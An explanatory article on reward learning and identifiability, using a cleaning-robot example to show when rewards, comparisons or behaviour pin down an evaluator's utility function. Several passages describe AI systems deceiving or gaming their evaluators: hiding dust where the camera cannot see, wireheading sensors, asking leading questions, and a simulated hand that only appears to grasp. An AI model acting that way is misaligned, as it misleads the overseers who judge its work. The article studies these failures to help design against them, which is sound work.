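# Inferring an evaluator's utility function from the rewards the evaluator gives

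## What does it mean for rewards to identify a utility function?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system uses somebody's feedback to infer what they want. In the simplest case, an agent acts, its environment (everything outside the agent that its actions can affect) changes in response, and an evaluator, usually a person, watches and enters a number, called the reward, at each step. The agent treats the rewards as evidence about the evaluator's utility function, which assigns each state of the world a number for how good the evaluator considers it. The agent's goal is to bring about states with high utility, not to receive high rewards.

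Designers have an agent infer a utility function from rewards because writing one by hand, which would remove the need for an evaluator, is hard. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a function is difficult to write for a vague goal like making people happy, and that it would also have to work on the agent's internal representation of the world, which its designers may be unable to read. An evaluator can give rewards without writing the function or understanding that representation. But the rewards may not single out one utility function, or even rule out enough of them for the agent to know what to do.

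### Three parties and a camera

As a hypothetical example, suppose a robot cleans a living room while its owner is at work. Each evening the owner looks at the room through a camera and enters a reward of 1 if all seems well and 0 if not. The state is the actual condition of the room, and an observation is what the robot or the owner sees of it. The owner's observation is the camera picture. The dust can end up in the bin, under the sofa, or on the open floor. The picture shows a bare floor in the first two cases, so the owner cannot tell them apart.

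A policy is a rule that picks the agent's next action from what it has seen so far, for instance "sweep whenever there is dust on the floor". The standard model for choosing a policy when the agent can't fully observe the state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by six parts: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, the possible observations, and the probability of each observation given the action and the state it led to. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the paper's example, a robot in an office building sometimes perceives a T-junction as an L-junction, so it keeps a probability for every place it might be and updates those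 probabilities after each move and observation.

Reward learning drops that model's assumption that the reward function is given. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, a forum post, replaces the reward function in a POMDP with a finite set of candidate reward functions and a rule that assigns them probabilities given any history of actions and observations.

Set-ups differ in what each party can see, and the difference matters a good deal. In *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, another forum post, the agent, the environment and the evaluator all read one shared record, to which they add actions, observations and rewards respectively. Everitt and Hutter let the evaluator see the state itself. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent see the state but gives the evaluator only observations. The cleaning robot example fits this last set-up, since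 the robot can see where it put the dust.

The owner's utility function could be either "clean" (dust is bad wherever it lies) or "tidy" (only dust in sight is bad).

| Where the dust is | What the camera shows | Utility under "clean" | Utility under "tidy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the bin | Bare floor | 1 | 1 |
| Under the sofa | Bare floor | 0 | 1 |
| On the open floor | Dusty floor | 0 | 0 |

The return is the total value of a sequence of states, usually with later states counting for less. If the discount factor is 0.9 per evening and the dust is in the bin, then on the floor, then in the bin again, the return for an owner of the "clean" kind is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.81. Lang and colleagues call the per-state value a reward function, but this reward is not the number an evaluator types in.

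The evaluator has beliefs about the state, and the agent has separate beliefs about the evaluator's utility function. A prior is a probability distribution held before seeing some piece of evidence, and a posterior is that distribution after it has been updated on the evidence using Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot starts at even odds between "clean" and "tidy". Before it starts work, the owner rates some photographs of other people's living rooms, taken from floor level. One shows a heap of dust under a sofa, and the owner enters 0. The owner hits the wrong key one time in ten, so a 0 for this photograph has probability 0.9 if "clean" is right and 0.1 if "tidy" is. The robot's posterior for "clean" is therefore 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. A second such photograph, also rated 0, would raise it to about 0.99.

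### Maximising the rewards, or what they are evidence for

We can now compare two robots that have both seen the owner rate one photograph. Each can carry the dust to the bin or push it under the sofa. A robot that uses the bin finishes before the owner looks on nine evenings in ten, while one that uses the sofa always finishes in time. The owner has never suspected that there is dust under the sofa and enters 1 for a bare floor, apart from typing errors.

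The first robot maximises the sum of the rewards. Binning brings an average reward of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 per evening and pushing brings 0.9, so it pushes. The second robot maximises the utility function that the rewards are evidence about. Binning is worth 0.9 under either candidate. Pushing is worth 0 under "clean" and 1 under "tidy", and the robot's posterior probability for "tidy" is 0.1, so the expected value of pushing is 0.1. The second robot therefore bins, and would push only if the probability of "tidy" rose above 0.9.

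Everitt and Hutter make the same distinction with a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the program's goal is to maximize reward, and it is clever enough, it can alter its sensors to report a win. Doing so would not help a program whose goal is to win the game on the board.

Inference by itself does not guarantee that the second robot is safe. Everitt and Hutter also prove that an agent can infer a utility function from rewards and still rank its actions exactly as a reward maximiser does. This happens when the agent assumes that each reward equals the utility of the actual state. If the agent considers being in state *s* with reward *r*, this assumption rules out every candidate utility function except those with *u*(*s*) = *r*, so the expected utility of *s* over the remaining candidates is *r*. Averaged over all the states and rewards an action might lead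 to, the action's expected utility therefore equals its expected reward. This gives the agent an incentive to seek evidence of high utility, even when that evidence is misleading.

The possibility of typing errors makes this problem less severe for the cleaning robot but doesn't remove it. If dust lands under the sofa and the owner enters 1, a robot that treats the 1 as a judgment of the real state lowers its probability for "clean" from 0.9 to 0.5. A second such evening lowers it to 0.1. A robot that allows for the camera doesn't change its probability, because it knows the owner would probably have entered 1 under either candidate.

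Something close to this has happened in practice. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes experiments in which people compared pairs of short video clips. The software looked for the reward function that best explained their choices, then trained an agent to score well on it. Although the agent was trained on an inferred reward function and not simply on approval, one simulated robot, meant to grasp objects, still learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth, without changing the inference method.

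### Too little data, or the wrong kind

The robot is still unsure after one photograph, but would not be after a thousand. Some uncertainty, though, would remain however much data one collected, and identifiability is the question of which kind one faces. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the term to a 1949 article by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. Koopmans proposed supposing that one already knew the full probability distribution of the observations, a limit that real observers approach but never reach, and asking what would remain unknown. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, gives a similar modern definition: a quantity is identified if, given a model, unlimited data of the available type would determine it uniquely. Two different values of the quantity must therefore imply different distributions of data, because no estimator can distinguish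 values that imply the same one.

In reward learning, whether rewards identify a utility function depends on the model, which includes assumptions about how the evaluator decides what reward to give. A result that holds under one set of assumptions can fail under another.

Floor-level photographs pass Lewbel's test. For a heap under a sofa, the owner enters 0 with probability 0.9 under "clean" and 0.1 under "tidy", so enough photographs will distinguish the two candidates. Evenings on the wall camera fail the test. Under both candidates, an owner who never suspects there is anything under the sofa enters 1 with probability 0.9 for a bare floor and 0.1 for a dusty one, so even a million evenings would not change the robot's odds.

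What it does then depends on its prior. At even odds, it values pushing at 0.5 and keeps using the bin. If its designers had given "tidy" a prior of 0.95 and the owner had rated no photographs, it would push dust under the sofa for as long as it ran, even with the same record of rewards. Manski's remedies for such cases are stronger assumptions, such as ruling out "tidy" from the start, or a different kind of data, such as the photographs. Adding an assumption is easier, but it works only if the assumption is true.

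### When several answers will do

Rewards don't need to identify a single utility function, because adding a constant to the return, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes which policy is best. (Multiplying by a negative number would reverse the ranking.) For example, if we multiply the "clean" utilities by 10 and subtract 3, dust in the bin scores 7 and dust anywhere else scores −3. Binning is then worth 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 3 = 6 and pushing is worth −3, where before they were worth 0.9 and 0. The gap is ten times as wide, but binning is still the better choice. The same holds in expected-utility theory, where the representation theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a utility function that is unique only up to these two changes.

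Adding a constant to every evening is harmless only if the robot cannot affect how many evenings there are. Otherwise, the constant gives it a reason to prolong the job or cut it short. Rescaling one candidate utility function doesn't change which action is best under that candidate, but the relative scale of two candidates matters while the robot is still averaging over them. For example, suppose "tidy" is multiplied by 100, "clean" is left unchanged, and the posterior for "clean" is 0.9. The robot then values pushing at 10 and binning at 9.81, so it pushes even though it considers "clean" nine times as likely as "tidy".

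Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn the distinction into a test. Let *f*(*u*) be the data that a utility function *u* would generate, and let *g*(*u*) be whatever one wants to compute from *u*, such as the best policy. The ambiguity in the data is harmless if any two utility functions that generate the same data also give the same result, that is, if *f*(*u*) = *f*(*u*′) always implies *g*(*u*) = *g*(*u*′).

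The wall camera fails this test because it cannot distinguish "clean" from "tidy", and the two call for different policies at the sofa, where dust can be hidden. Without the sofa, the camera still cannot show which one the owner wants, but the bin is the best place for the dust either way, so the ambiguity does no harm. Whether ambiguity is harmful therefore depends on both the data and the task. For an agent that has to act, rewards identify a utility function well enough when all the utility functions consistent with them have the same best policy.

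### What the evaluator contributes

Whether rewards identify a utility function depends on three facts about the evaluator, the first of which is what the evaluator sees. The photographs were enough to settle a question about which the wall camera provided no evidence.

The second is what the evaluator believes about the part that is out of sight. Suppose the wall camera stays, but the owner now suspects that one bare floor in five has a heap of dust under the sofa. The owner can enter any number from 0 to 1 and reports the expected utility without typing errors. A bare floor now gets 0.8 from an owner of the "clean" kind and 1 from one of the "tidy" kind. The picture is the same as before, but the owner's suspicion makes the two candidate utility functions produce different rewards. The robot can use this difference only if it knows how suspicious the owner is, because an entry of 0.8 could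 also come from somebody who half minds hidden dust and expects it behind two bare floors in five.

In the third step, the evaluator turns belief and utility into a number. If the suspicious owner gives a thumbs-up whenever expected utility exceeds one half, 0.8 and 1 both get a thumbs-up, so the reward is again the same for both. Comparisons can reveal the difference. Lang and colleagues assume an evaluator who picks the better-looking of two observation sequences with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is the difference in expected return and β measures how sharply the evaluator discriminates. With β = 1, the "clean" owner prefers a bare floor to a dusty one 69% of the time and the "tidy" owner 73%. Given enough comparisons, a robot could use that gap to tell the owners apart, but only if it knew β, because at β = 1.25 the "clean" owner would also prefer the bare floor 73% of the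 time.

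## How does an agent infer a utility function from an evaluator's rewards?

An agent can allow for an evaluator's camera, suspicions and typing errors only if it has a model of how they affect the rewards. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed a general design that leaves this model for others to supply. His value learner starts out not knowing its utility function, learns about it, and maximises it. Dewey objected that ordinary reinforcement learning's goal of maximising expected rewards doesn't match human goals. His agent instead gets "a pool of possible utility functions" (quoted in LessWrong's *value learning* entry) and a rule that assigns each one a probability given an interaction history, the record of the agent's actions and observations so far.

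*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post, explains how such an agent chooses. For each available action, the agent considers every future history that could follow. It works out how probable each utility function would be at the end of that history, averages the history's utility using those probabilities, and weights the result by how likely the history is. It then takes the action with the highest total. In symbols, the value of action *a* after history *h* is

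Σ P(*h*′ | *h*, *a*) × [Σ P(*U* | *h*′) × *U*(*h*′)],

where the outer sum runs over complete future histories *h*′ and the inner sum over the utility functions *U* in the pool.

Dewey's design works only if the designers supply P(*U* | *h*′), the rule for what counts as evidence, and a bad rule can do a lot of damage. *Value learners & wireheading* describes a drone that can take a sandwich to its owner's home or workplace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner is equally likely to want it at either place. Delivery to the wrong place is worth 0, correct delivery to the home 1, and correct delivery to the workplace 0.6, because the sandwich gets cold on the way. The drone can ask a neutral question, which the owner answers truthfully, or a leading question, to which the owner always answers "home".

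If the rule treats every answer as true, the neutral question is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The leading question is worth 1, because the drone always ends up certain that the owner wants the sandwich at home, so the drone asks that one. Under Bayes' rule, the answer to the leading question would be no evidence, since the owner would have said "home" in either case. The drone would still be at even odds, its best action would be worth 0.5, and it would ask the neutral question. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some kinds of agent have a motive to influence which values they learn, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive.

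The agent in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* resembles a value learner that uses the evaluator's rewards as evidence. Its designer supplies the missing rule by specifying how probable each reward is under each utility function. The formulas below are reconstructed from the post's verbal description, so the notation may differ from the original.

### One world with many possible starting points

The agent's model of its environment is a universal POMDP without a reward function. Its infinite set of states contains, as separate regions, every POMDP that a computer program could calculate and whose states are countable (can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). In one region, sweeping to the left puts the dust in a bin. In another it puts the dust under a sofa, and in a third the camera replays yesterday's picture.

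With this map, the agent can treat uncertainty about how the world works as uncertainty about the starting state *s*₀. It assigns a probability to each possible *s*₀ and updates those probabilities as observations come in, so it doesn't need a separate list of theories about bins, sofas and cameras. The state completely determines the observation, whereas in the standard POMDP the observation can be partly random. This doesn't limit what the map can represent, because a camera that fails at random can be represented by two versions of each state, one with the camera working and one with it broken.

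The agent is uncertain about three things:

- the starting state *s*₀;
- the evaluator's prior *p* over starting states;
- the evaluator's utility function *u*, which assigns a number to each sequence of states.

The evaluator may have mistaken or eccentric views about the world, so the agent gives some probability to every computable prior *p*. It also gives some probability to every computable utility function *u*. Both lists are infinite, but probabilities over an infinite list can sum to 1, for example if the first entry gets 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The agent initially gives probability *w*(*s*₀, *p*, *u*) to each combination of *s*₀, *p* and *u*.

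### From the evaluator's beliefs to a reward

At each time step *t*, the agent takes an action *a*ₜ, the world moves to a new state *s*ₜ, and that state produces an observation *o*ₜ, which both the agent and the evaluator see. The evaluator then updates on the actions and observations using Bayes' rule. The evaluator's posterior probability for a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ is proportional to

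*p*(*s*₀) × T(*s*₁ | *s*₀, *a*₁) × … × T(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ)

if the sequence would have produced exactly the observations in the record, and is 0 if not. Here T is the probability on the map that an action leads from one state to the next. Past rewards play no part in the update, since the evaluator learns nothing about the world from their own entries.

Finally, the evaluator draws one sequence at random from this posterior and enters its utility as the reward *r*ₜ, which we can call a sampled reward. The evaluator draws a whole new sequence at every step, so Tuesday's reward might come from a sequence in which Monday's dust went into the bin, and Wednesday's reward from one in which the same dust went under the sofa.

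Suppose we change the cleaning robot example so that the robot, like its owner, sees only the camera picture. The robot sweeps to the left, where it is certain there is a sofa, and the picture shows a bare floor. The robot knows that its owner thinks there is an 80% chance that the dust went into a bin and a 20% chance that it went under a sofa. The sampled reward from a "clean" owner is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, while the reward from a "tidy" owner is always 1. If the robot starts with even odds, a reward of 1 lowers its probability for "clean" to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 0.44, and a reward of 0 raises it to 1.

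The robot expects a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and a reward of 0 with probability 0.1. Its average probability for "clean" after seeing the reward is therefore 0.9 × 0.444 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, the same as before. The average stays the same for any agent that updates by Bayes' rule and predicts the evidence using the same model. The drone chose its leading question because it expected the rewards to favour a convenient utility function. The robot can't choose an action for that reason, though it can choose actions that will teach it more.

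Sampled rewards can also carry more information than mean rewards, which equal the evaluator's expected utility. For example, sampled rewards can distinguish the two owners whose mean reward for a bare floor was 0.8. The "clean" owner who suspects that one bare floor in five hides dust enters 0 on about a fifth of the evenings with a bare floor. The owner who half minds hidden dust never enters 0, and enters 0.5 on about two fifths of those evenings.

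### Choosing one policy for every case

The designers fix a horizon *m*, the number of steps that count. At the start, the agent picks the policy with the highest value of

Σ *w*(*s*₀, *p*, *u*) × E[*u*(*s*₀, …, *s*ₘ)]

and follows it to the end. The sum runs over all combinations of starting state, prior and utility function, and E is the average over everything that could happen if the agent followed the policy in that case.

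This formula uses the states that the world actually passes through, not the ones the evaluator samples, so sweeping to the left is worth only 0.5 to the robot, even though the robot expects a reward of 0.9 for doing it.

Rewards are useful to the agent, even though they don't appear in the quantity it maximises, because it has to choose a single policy without knowing the true combination of *s*₀, *p* and *u*. That policy can do different things after different rewards. If the agent could choose a separate policy for each combination, it would have no use for rewards.

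The post also describes the calculation backward from the final step. For every complete history of actions, observations and rewards, the agent averages the utility over its posterior on state sequences and utility functions. At each earlier step, it picks the action with the highest average utility over what might come next, assuming that it will also choose the best actions later.

A commenter on the post worked out an example small enough to solve by hand. The states, actions and observations are all labelled from 0 to 10. The agent starts in state 0 and acts twice. Each action takes it to the state with the same label, and the agent and evaluator both see that label. There are two equally probable utility functions, the sum of the labels visited and the negative of that sum.

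If the agent takes the same action both times, its expected utility is 0, because it loses under one utility function whatever it gains under the other. Suppose it takes action 5 first. The evaluator can see exactly where they are, so the reward is 5 under the first utility function and −5 under the second. The agent then takes action 10 if the reward was positive and action 0 if it was negative. The total utility is 5 + 10 = 15 in the first case and −5 + 0 = −5 in the second, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × (−5) = 5.

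There is nothing special about starting with 5. If the first action is any number *k* from 1 to 10, the expected utility is

0.5 × (*k* + 10) + 0.5 × (−*k* + 0) = 5.

The *k* cancels because the agent takes its first action before it has any evidence about the sign, so its expected gain comes entirely from the second action. Starting with 0 is worse because the reward is 0 under both utility functions. The agent then takes its second action still at even odds, and its expected utility is 0. Starting with 1 is as good a test as starting with 10, but only because the evaluator's reward has no noise. If the rewards were off by a few points in either direction, a first action of 10 would separate the two signs much more reliably.

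The value of the test also depends on how sure the evaluator is about the state. Suppose instead that, after the first action, the evaluator gives probability 0.8 to the true state and 0.2 to a lookalike state that has a utility of 0 either way. The sampled reward is now 0 one time in five, and the agent then learns nothing. Its expected utility falls from 5 to 0.8 × 5 = 4. The post's conjecture that the agent doesn't try to deceive the evaluator relies on this link between what the evaluator knows and what the agent can learn from the rewards.

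### When the evidence is a whole reward function

An agent can also learn from a reward function written in advance, instead of from numbers an evaluator enters while the agent acts. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider a designer who writes a complete reward function with a particular training environment in mind. Their robot treats this function, which they call the proxy, as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that the designer is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores higher under the designer's true reward function.

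Each reward function in their model is a list of weights *w* on features of the robot's path, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. (This *w* is unrelated to the credences above.) Let φ̃ be the average features of the path that the robot would take in the training environment if it followed the proxy. The robot's posterior for the true weights is then

P(*w* | proxy) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w*·φ̃) / Z(*w*).

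The product *w*·φ̃ measures how good that path is according to *w*, and β measures how competent the robot assumes the designer is. Z(*w*) sums the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written. A candidate *w* therefore gains probability if the proxy the designer chose scores well under *w* compared with the alternatives.

In the paper's main example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She doesn't anticipate lava, so her proxy has no penalty for it. Two candidates for her true weights might differ only in how bad lava is. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava feature is 0 on every path any proxy could produce there. The lava weight then has no effect on *w*·φ̃ or on Z(*w*). The two candidates therefore keep their prior odds, which means the missing penalty is no evidence that Alice doesn't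 mind lava.

The robot must also decide how to act under this uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward over the posterior is the same as maximising the average reward function, which ignores how uncertain the robot is. They instead have the robot choose the path whose lowest reward across a sample of candidate reward functions is highest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short cut across the lava is worth 1 if lava is harmless and −10 if it isn't, that going round is worth 0, and that the robot thinks lava is harmful with probability 0.05. The short cut has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, so a robot that maximises expected value crosses. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round, because the short cut could be worth −10.

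This kind of caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, the paper's example. Another problem is that the worst case is sensitive to constants that don't change the gap in expected value between the options. If we add 20 to both values under the "harmful" candidate, the short cut is worth 10 and going round is worth 20. The worst case is now 1 for the short cut and 0 for going round, so the cautious robot crosses, even though the gap is still 0.45. The robot therefore needs a common reference point for all the candidates. In the paper's trials, the average features from the training environment worked best.

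The experiments measured how often a robot ran into lava on small grid maps. Lava covered 5% of the squares in the test maps and none in the training maps. When lava had its own feature, the cautious robot avoided it far more reliably than one that followed the proxy literally. It still did so when it had only 50 raw measurements per square and no lava feature. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as one of the familiar terrains, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target. This is good evidence that the idea works in a toy world, but the rewards were always linear in the features, and the error model was simple. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the error model doesn't cover designers who make systematic mistakes.

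A commenter on *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* thought the post was more specific than inverse reward design about how the evaluator acts and more general about the environment. The author replied that both designs specify only how the agent *believes* the evaluator acts, and that the agent in the post has much more general beliefs about this. Inverse reward design assumes the designer has one known environment in mind, while the agent in the post considers every computable prior. The author expected this agent to behave much like an inverse reward design robot if it were sure that the evaluator was certain of being in the training environment.

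That seems right about what the agent would learn. An evaluator who is certain there is no lava never samples a sequence containing lava, so the rewards carry no direct information about how bad lava is. But the two agents could still act differently, because the agent in the post maximises expected utility. With the numbers above, it would take the short cut, while the cautious robot would go round.

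### What the construction assumes

The agent in the post needs unlimited computation because it has to keep track of every computable world, prior and utility function, and plan for every history that could arise. The most similar well-studied design is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers all environments that a program can describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximises the expected sum of its rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace that sum with a general utility function of the whole interaction history. They take the utility function as given, so their work addresses how such an agent would plan, but not how it would infer anything from an evaluator.

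They show that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, the agent gets a single payment of 1 − 1/*t* if it first presses a button at step *t*. It must press at some point to get the payment, but waiting one more step is always better. The fixed horizon in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* rules out this endless delay. With a horizon of 100, the agent would press at step 100 and get 0.99.

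A harder problem is that some programs predict the first part of a history and then stop predicting. No algorithm can filter out all such programs, so AIXI has to include them, and when they stop, its probabilities for what comes next add up to less than one. One can read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that reading it as ignorance about what comes next is equally natural, and they examine a rule that assumes the worst possible continuation.

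The choice between these readings can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step, while a risky action has an equal chance of giving a reward of 2 or ending the interaction. The first step's reward is weighted by 1/2, and the weight halves at each later step. Always playing safe has a value of 1. Always taking the risk has a value of 2/3 if the end means death, with no further reward. If the end means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, since no lower reward is possible in this example. Always taking the risk then has a value of 4/3, so the agent prefers it to playing safe.

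Even in favourable cases, a program can only approximate the value of the best policy from below. Its estimates rise towards the true value, but it can't determine how far off they are. The agent in the post faces at least this difficulty, since it also has to average over evaluators' priors and utility functions. Any real system would have to use a much smaller set of candidates, which might not include the true one.

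The construction also assumes that the evaluator's beliefs and utility function are about states on the agent's own map. The map contains every computable world, so it can represent almost any picture of the world that an evaluator might hold. But what the agent learns about one region of the map may not carry over to another. If the owner believes in a bin that doesn't exist, the rewards are evidence about how much the owner values states in the region with the bin, while the robot has to act in the region with the sofa. The rewards help it there only if its prior links the two regions, for instance by favouring utility functions that treat dust similarly in both. The post allows all computable utility functions, and many of those have no such link.

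The last assumption is that the evaluator samples from a posterior. The post acknowledges that human evaluators won't do this, since they would have to write down their utility function and draw from their beliefs. The agent only believes that they do, so its inference can go wrong if they do something else, whether out of habit or because they see an advantage in misreporting.

Suppose a "clean" owner thinks there is a one in five chance of hidden dust whenever the floor is bare, and enters the mean reward, 0.8, each time. A robot that expects sampled rewards can't explain this with either "clean" or "tidy", because neither gives any state a utility of 0.8. If its pool includes a utility function that gives dust in the bin 0.8, the robot will come to favor that function and infer that the owner is certain the dust is in the bin. This explanation fits every entry, so more such evenings would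 only make the robot more confident in it.

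## What do rewards reveal when the evaluator sees everything?

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner installs more cameras, including one under the sofa, and the robot can also see where all the dust is. The owner's posterior now puts all its probability on what actually happened. Sampled and mean rewards both equal the utility of the actual state, so it no longer matters which kind the robot expects. If the owner makes no typing errors, the robot can tell "clean" from "tidy" after a single evening with dust under the sofa, which it couldn't do after a million evenings when the owner had only the wall camera.

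Typing errors slow the inference but don't prevent it. If each entry is the true utility plus an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of *n* entries for the same state has a standard error of σ/√*n*. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many entries.

If the owner hits the wrong key one time in ten, the errors don't average to zero. The average entry tends to 0.9 for a state worth 1 and to 0.1 for a state worth 0. Each entry has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so the standard error of the average is 0.1 after nine entries and 0.01 after 900. A robot that knows the error rate can recover the true values from these averages. A robot that doesn't know the rate can still rank the states correctly as long as the owner is right more often than wrong, because the errors then shrink the gap between good and bad states without reversing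 it.

Errors that depend on the state are worse. If the owner always enters a reward that is 0.2 too high when dust is under the sofa, more entries only make the robot more confident in an estimate that is 0.2 too high for that state.

### Comparisons between whole sequences

Many systems learn from comparisons between sequences instead of numbers. Under the choice formula introduced earlier, the evaluator picks the first of two sequences with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)). With an evaluator who sees everything, *d* is the first sequence's actual return minus the second's. Solving for it gives

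*d* = (1/β) × ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

For example, let β = 1 and consider three possible weeks, A, B and C. The owner prefers A to C 88% of the time and B to C 82% of the time. By the formula, A's return is about 2 above C's and B's is about 1.5 above C's. If C's return is an unknown number *c*, the three returns are about *c* + 2, *c* + 1.5 and *c*. The robot can place every other week the same way, by comparing it with C. But the robot can't learn *c* from any comparison, because *c* is part of both weeks' returns and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

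Skalse and colleagues proved in general that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the return up to an additive constant. Lang and colleagues point out that this is enough to determine the best policy. If the robot doesn't know β, it learns only β*d*, so it also can't recover the scale of the returns, but it doesn't need the scale to find the best policy.

The owner's mistakes are useful because their frequency can show how much better one week is than another. Suppose one policy leads to week B for certain, while another leads to A or C with equal probability. With the returns above, the first policy is better, with an expected return of 1.5 against 1. An owner who never made mistakes would reveal only that A beats B and B beats C. Returns of 2, 0.5 and 0 would fit that order too, but they would make the second policy better. The frequency of mistakes shows the size of the gaps only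 if mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, in the way the formula assumes. An owner who picked the worse week one time in ten regardless of the gap would reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

### Potential shaping

Even if the robot knows the return of every sequence, it may not know how good each step was. Suppose a room is either dusty or spotless. Each evening the robot can leave the room as it is, sweep it if it is dusty, or spill dust in it if it is spotless. The discount factor is 0.9. Here are two ways the owner might value an evening.

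| What happens that evening | Utility under the first function | Utility under the second function |
|---|---|---|
| A dusty room stays dusty | 0 | 0 |
| The robot sweeps a dusty room | 0 | 9 |
| A spotless room stays spotless | 1 | 0 |
| The robot dirties a spotless room | 1 | −9 |

The first function gives 1 for every evening that begins with a spotless room. The second gives 9 for sweeping and −9 for making a mess. If the room starts dusty, both give the same return for any behavior. Sweeping at once and keeping the room spotless returns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 under the first and 9 + 0 + 0 + … = 9 under the second. Never sweeping returns 0 under both. A robot that sweeps and spills on alternate evenings gets about 4.74 under both, so the second function doesn't encourage it to make messes in order to clean them up.

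The second function comes from the first by potential shaping, a change of the form

*u*₂(*s*, *s*′) = *u*₁(*s*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where *s* is the present state, *s*′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state. In this example, Φ is 0 for a dusty room and 10 for a spotless one. Sweeping therefore gets an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, while keeping a spotless room spotless gets an extra 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1.

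Over a long sequence, nearly all these extras cancel. Entering a state adds its discounted potential, and leaving it at the next step subtracts the same amount. Only the potential of the starting state remains, so shaping lowers the return of every sequence that starts in *s* by Φ(*s*). The agent can't change where it started, so its best policy stays the same. (With a fixed horizon, the potential must also be zero at the end, or the agent would have a reason to finish in a state with a high potential.)

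If the room always starts dusty, neither comparisons between whole sequences nor an exact score for each sequence can distinguish the two functions. A reward at every step can, because when a spotless room stays spotless, the owner enters 1 under the first function and 0 under the second. Comparisons would also work if some sequences started with a dusty room and others with a spotless one. Starting dusty and sweeping scores 9 under both functions, while starting spotless and staying that way scores 10 under the first and 0 under the second, so the two functions rank these sequences in opposite orders.

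### What behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a third kind of evidence, how somebody acts. The robot might watch its owner clean the room at weekends and infer what the owner values. It can infer less from actions than from comparisons, because an owner in a dusty room chooses only among the actions available there and never chooses whether to start in a dusty room or a spotless one.

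Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much remains open. They assume a person who tends to choose better actions more often but sometimes chooses worse ones, with a known degree of randomness λ. If π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the person takes action *a* in state *s*, then every utility function that fits the behaviour has the form

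*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ ln π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ E[*v*(*s*′)],

where E is the average over possible next states. Behaviour fixes the first term, but *v* can be any function of the state. The other two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −*v*.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With two states and two actions in each, there are four unknown utilities. The owner's behaviour gives us two independent numbers, the probability of sweeping a dusty room and the probability of dirtying a spotless one. That leaves one number free in each state.

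Economists found this result earlier, in work on dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and shows that the economists' model and the machine-learning one predict the same behaviour. If people never made mistakes, their behaviour would reveal even less. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) notes that an optimal agent's behaviour always fits a utility function that gives every state the same value, because every policy is optimal under that function.

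Extra assumptions, such as that utility depends only on the present state, can remove the freedom to reshape. This assumption rules out the second function in the table, whose value for an evening that begins spotless depends on what the robot does next. In some environments, reshaping with other potentials is still possible. According to Kang, state utilities are fixed up to a constant exactly when every non-constant potential would make the adjustment depend on the action.

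Another option, common in economics, is to use an "anchor" action whose utility is already known in every state. In a classic model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, because the modeller knows what a new engine costs. For the robot, it would be enough to know that leaving the room alone is worth 0 when it is dusty and 1 when it is spotless, because only the first function fits those values.

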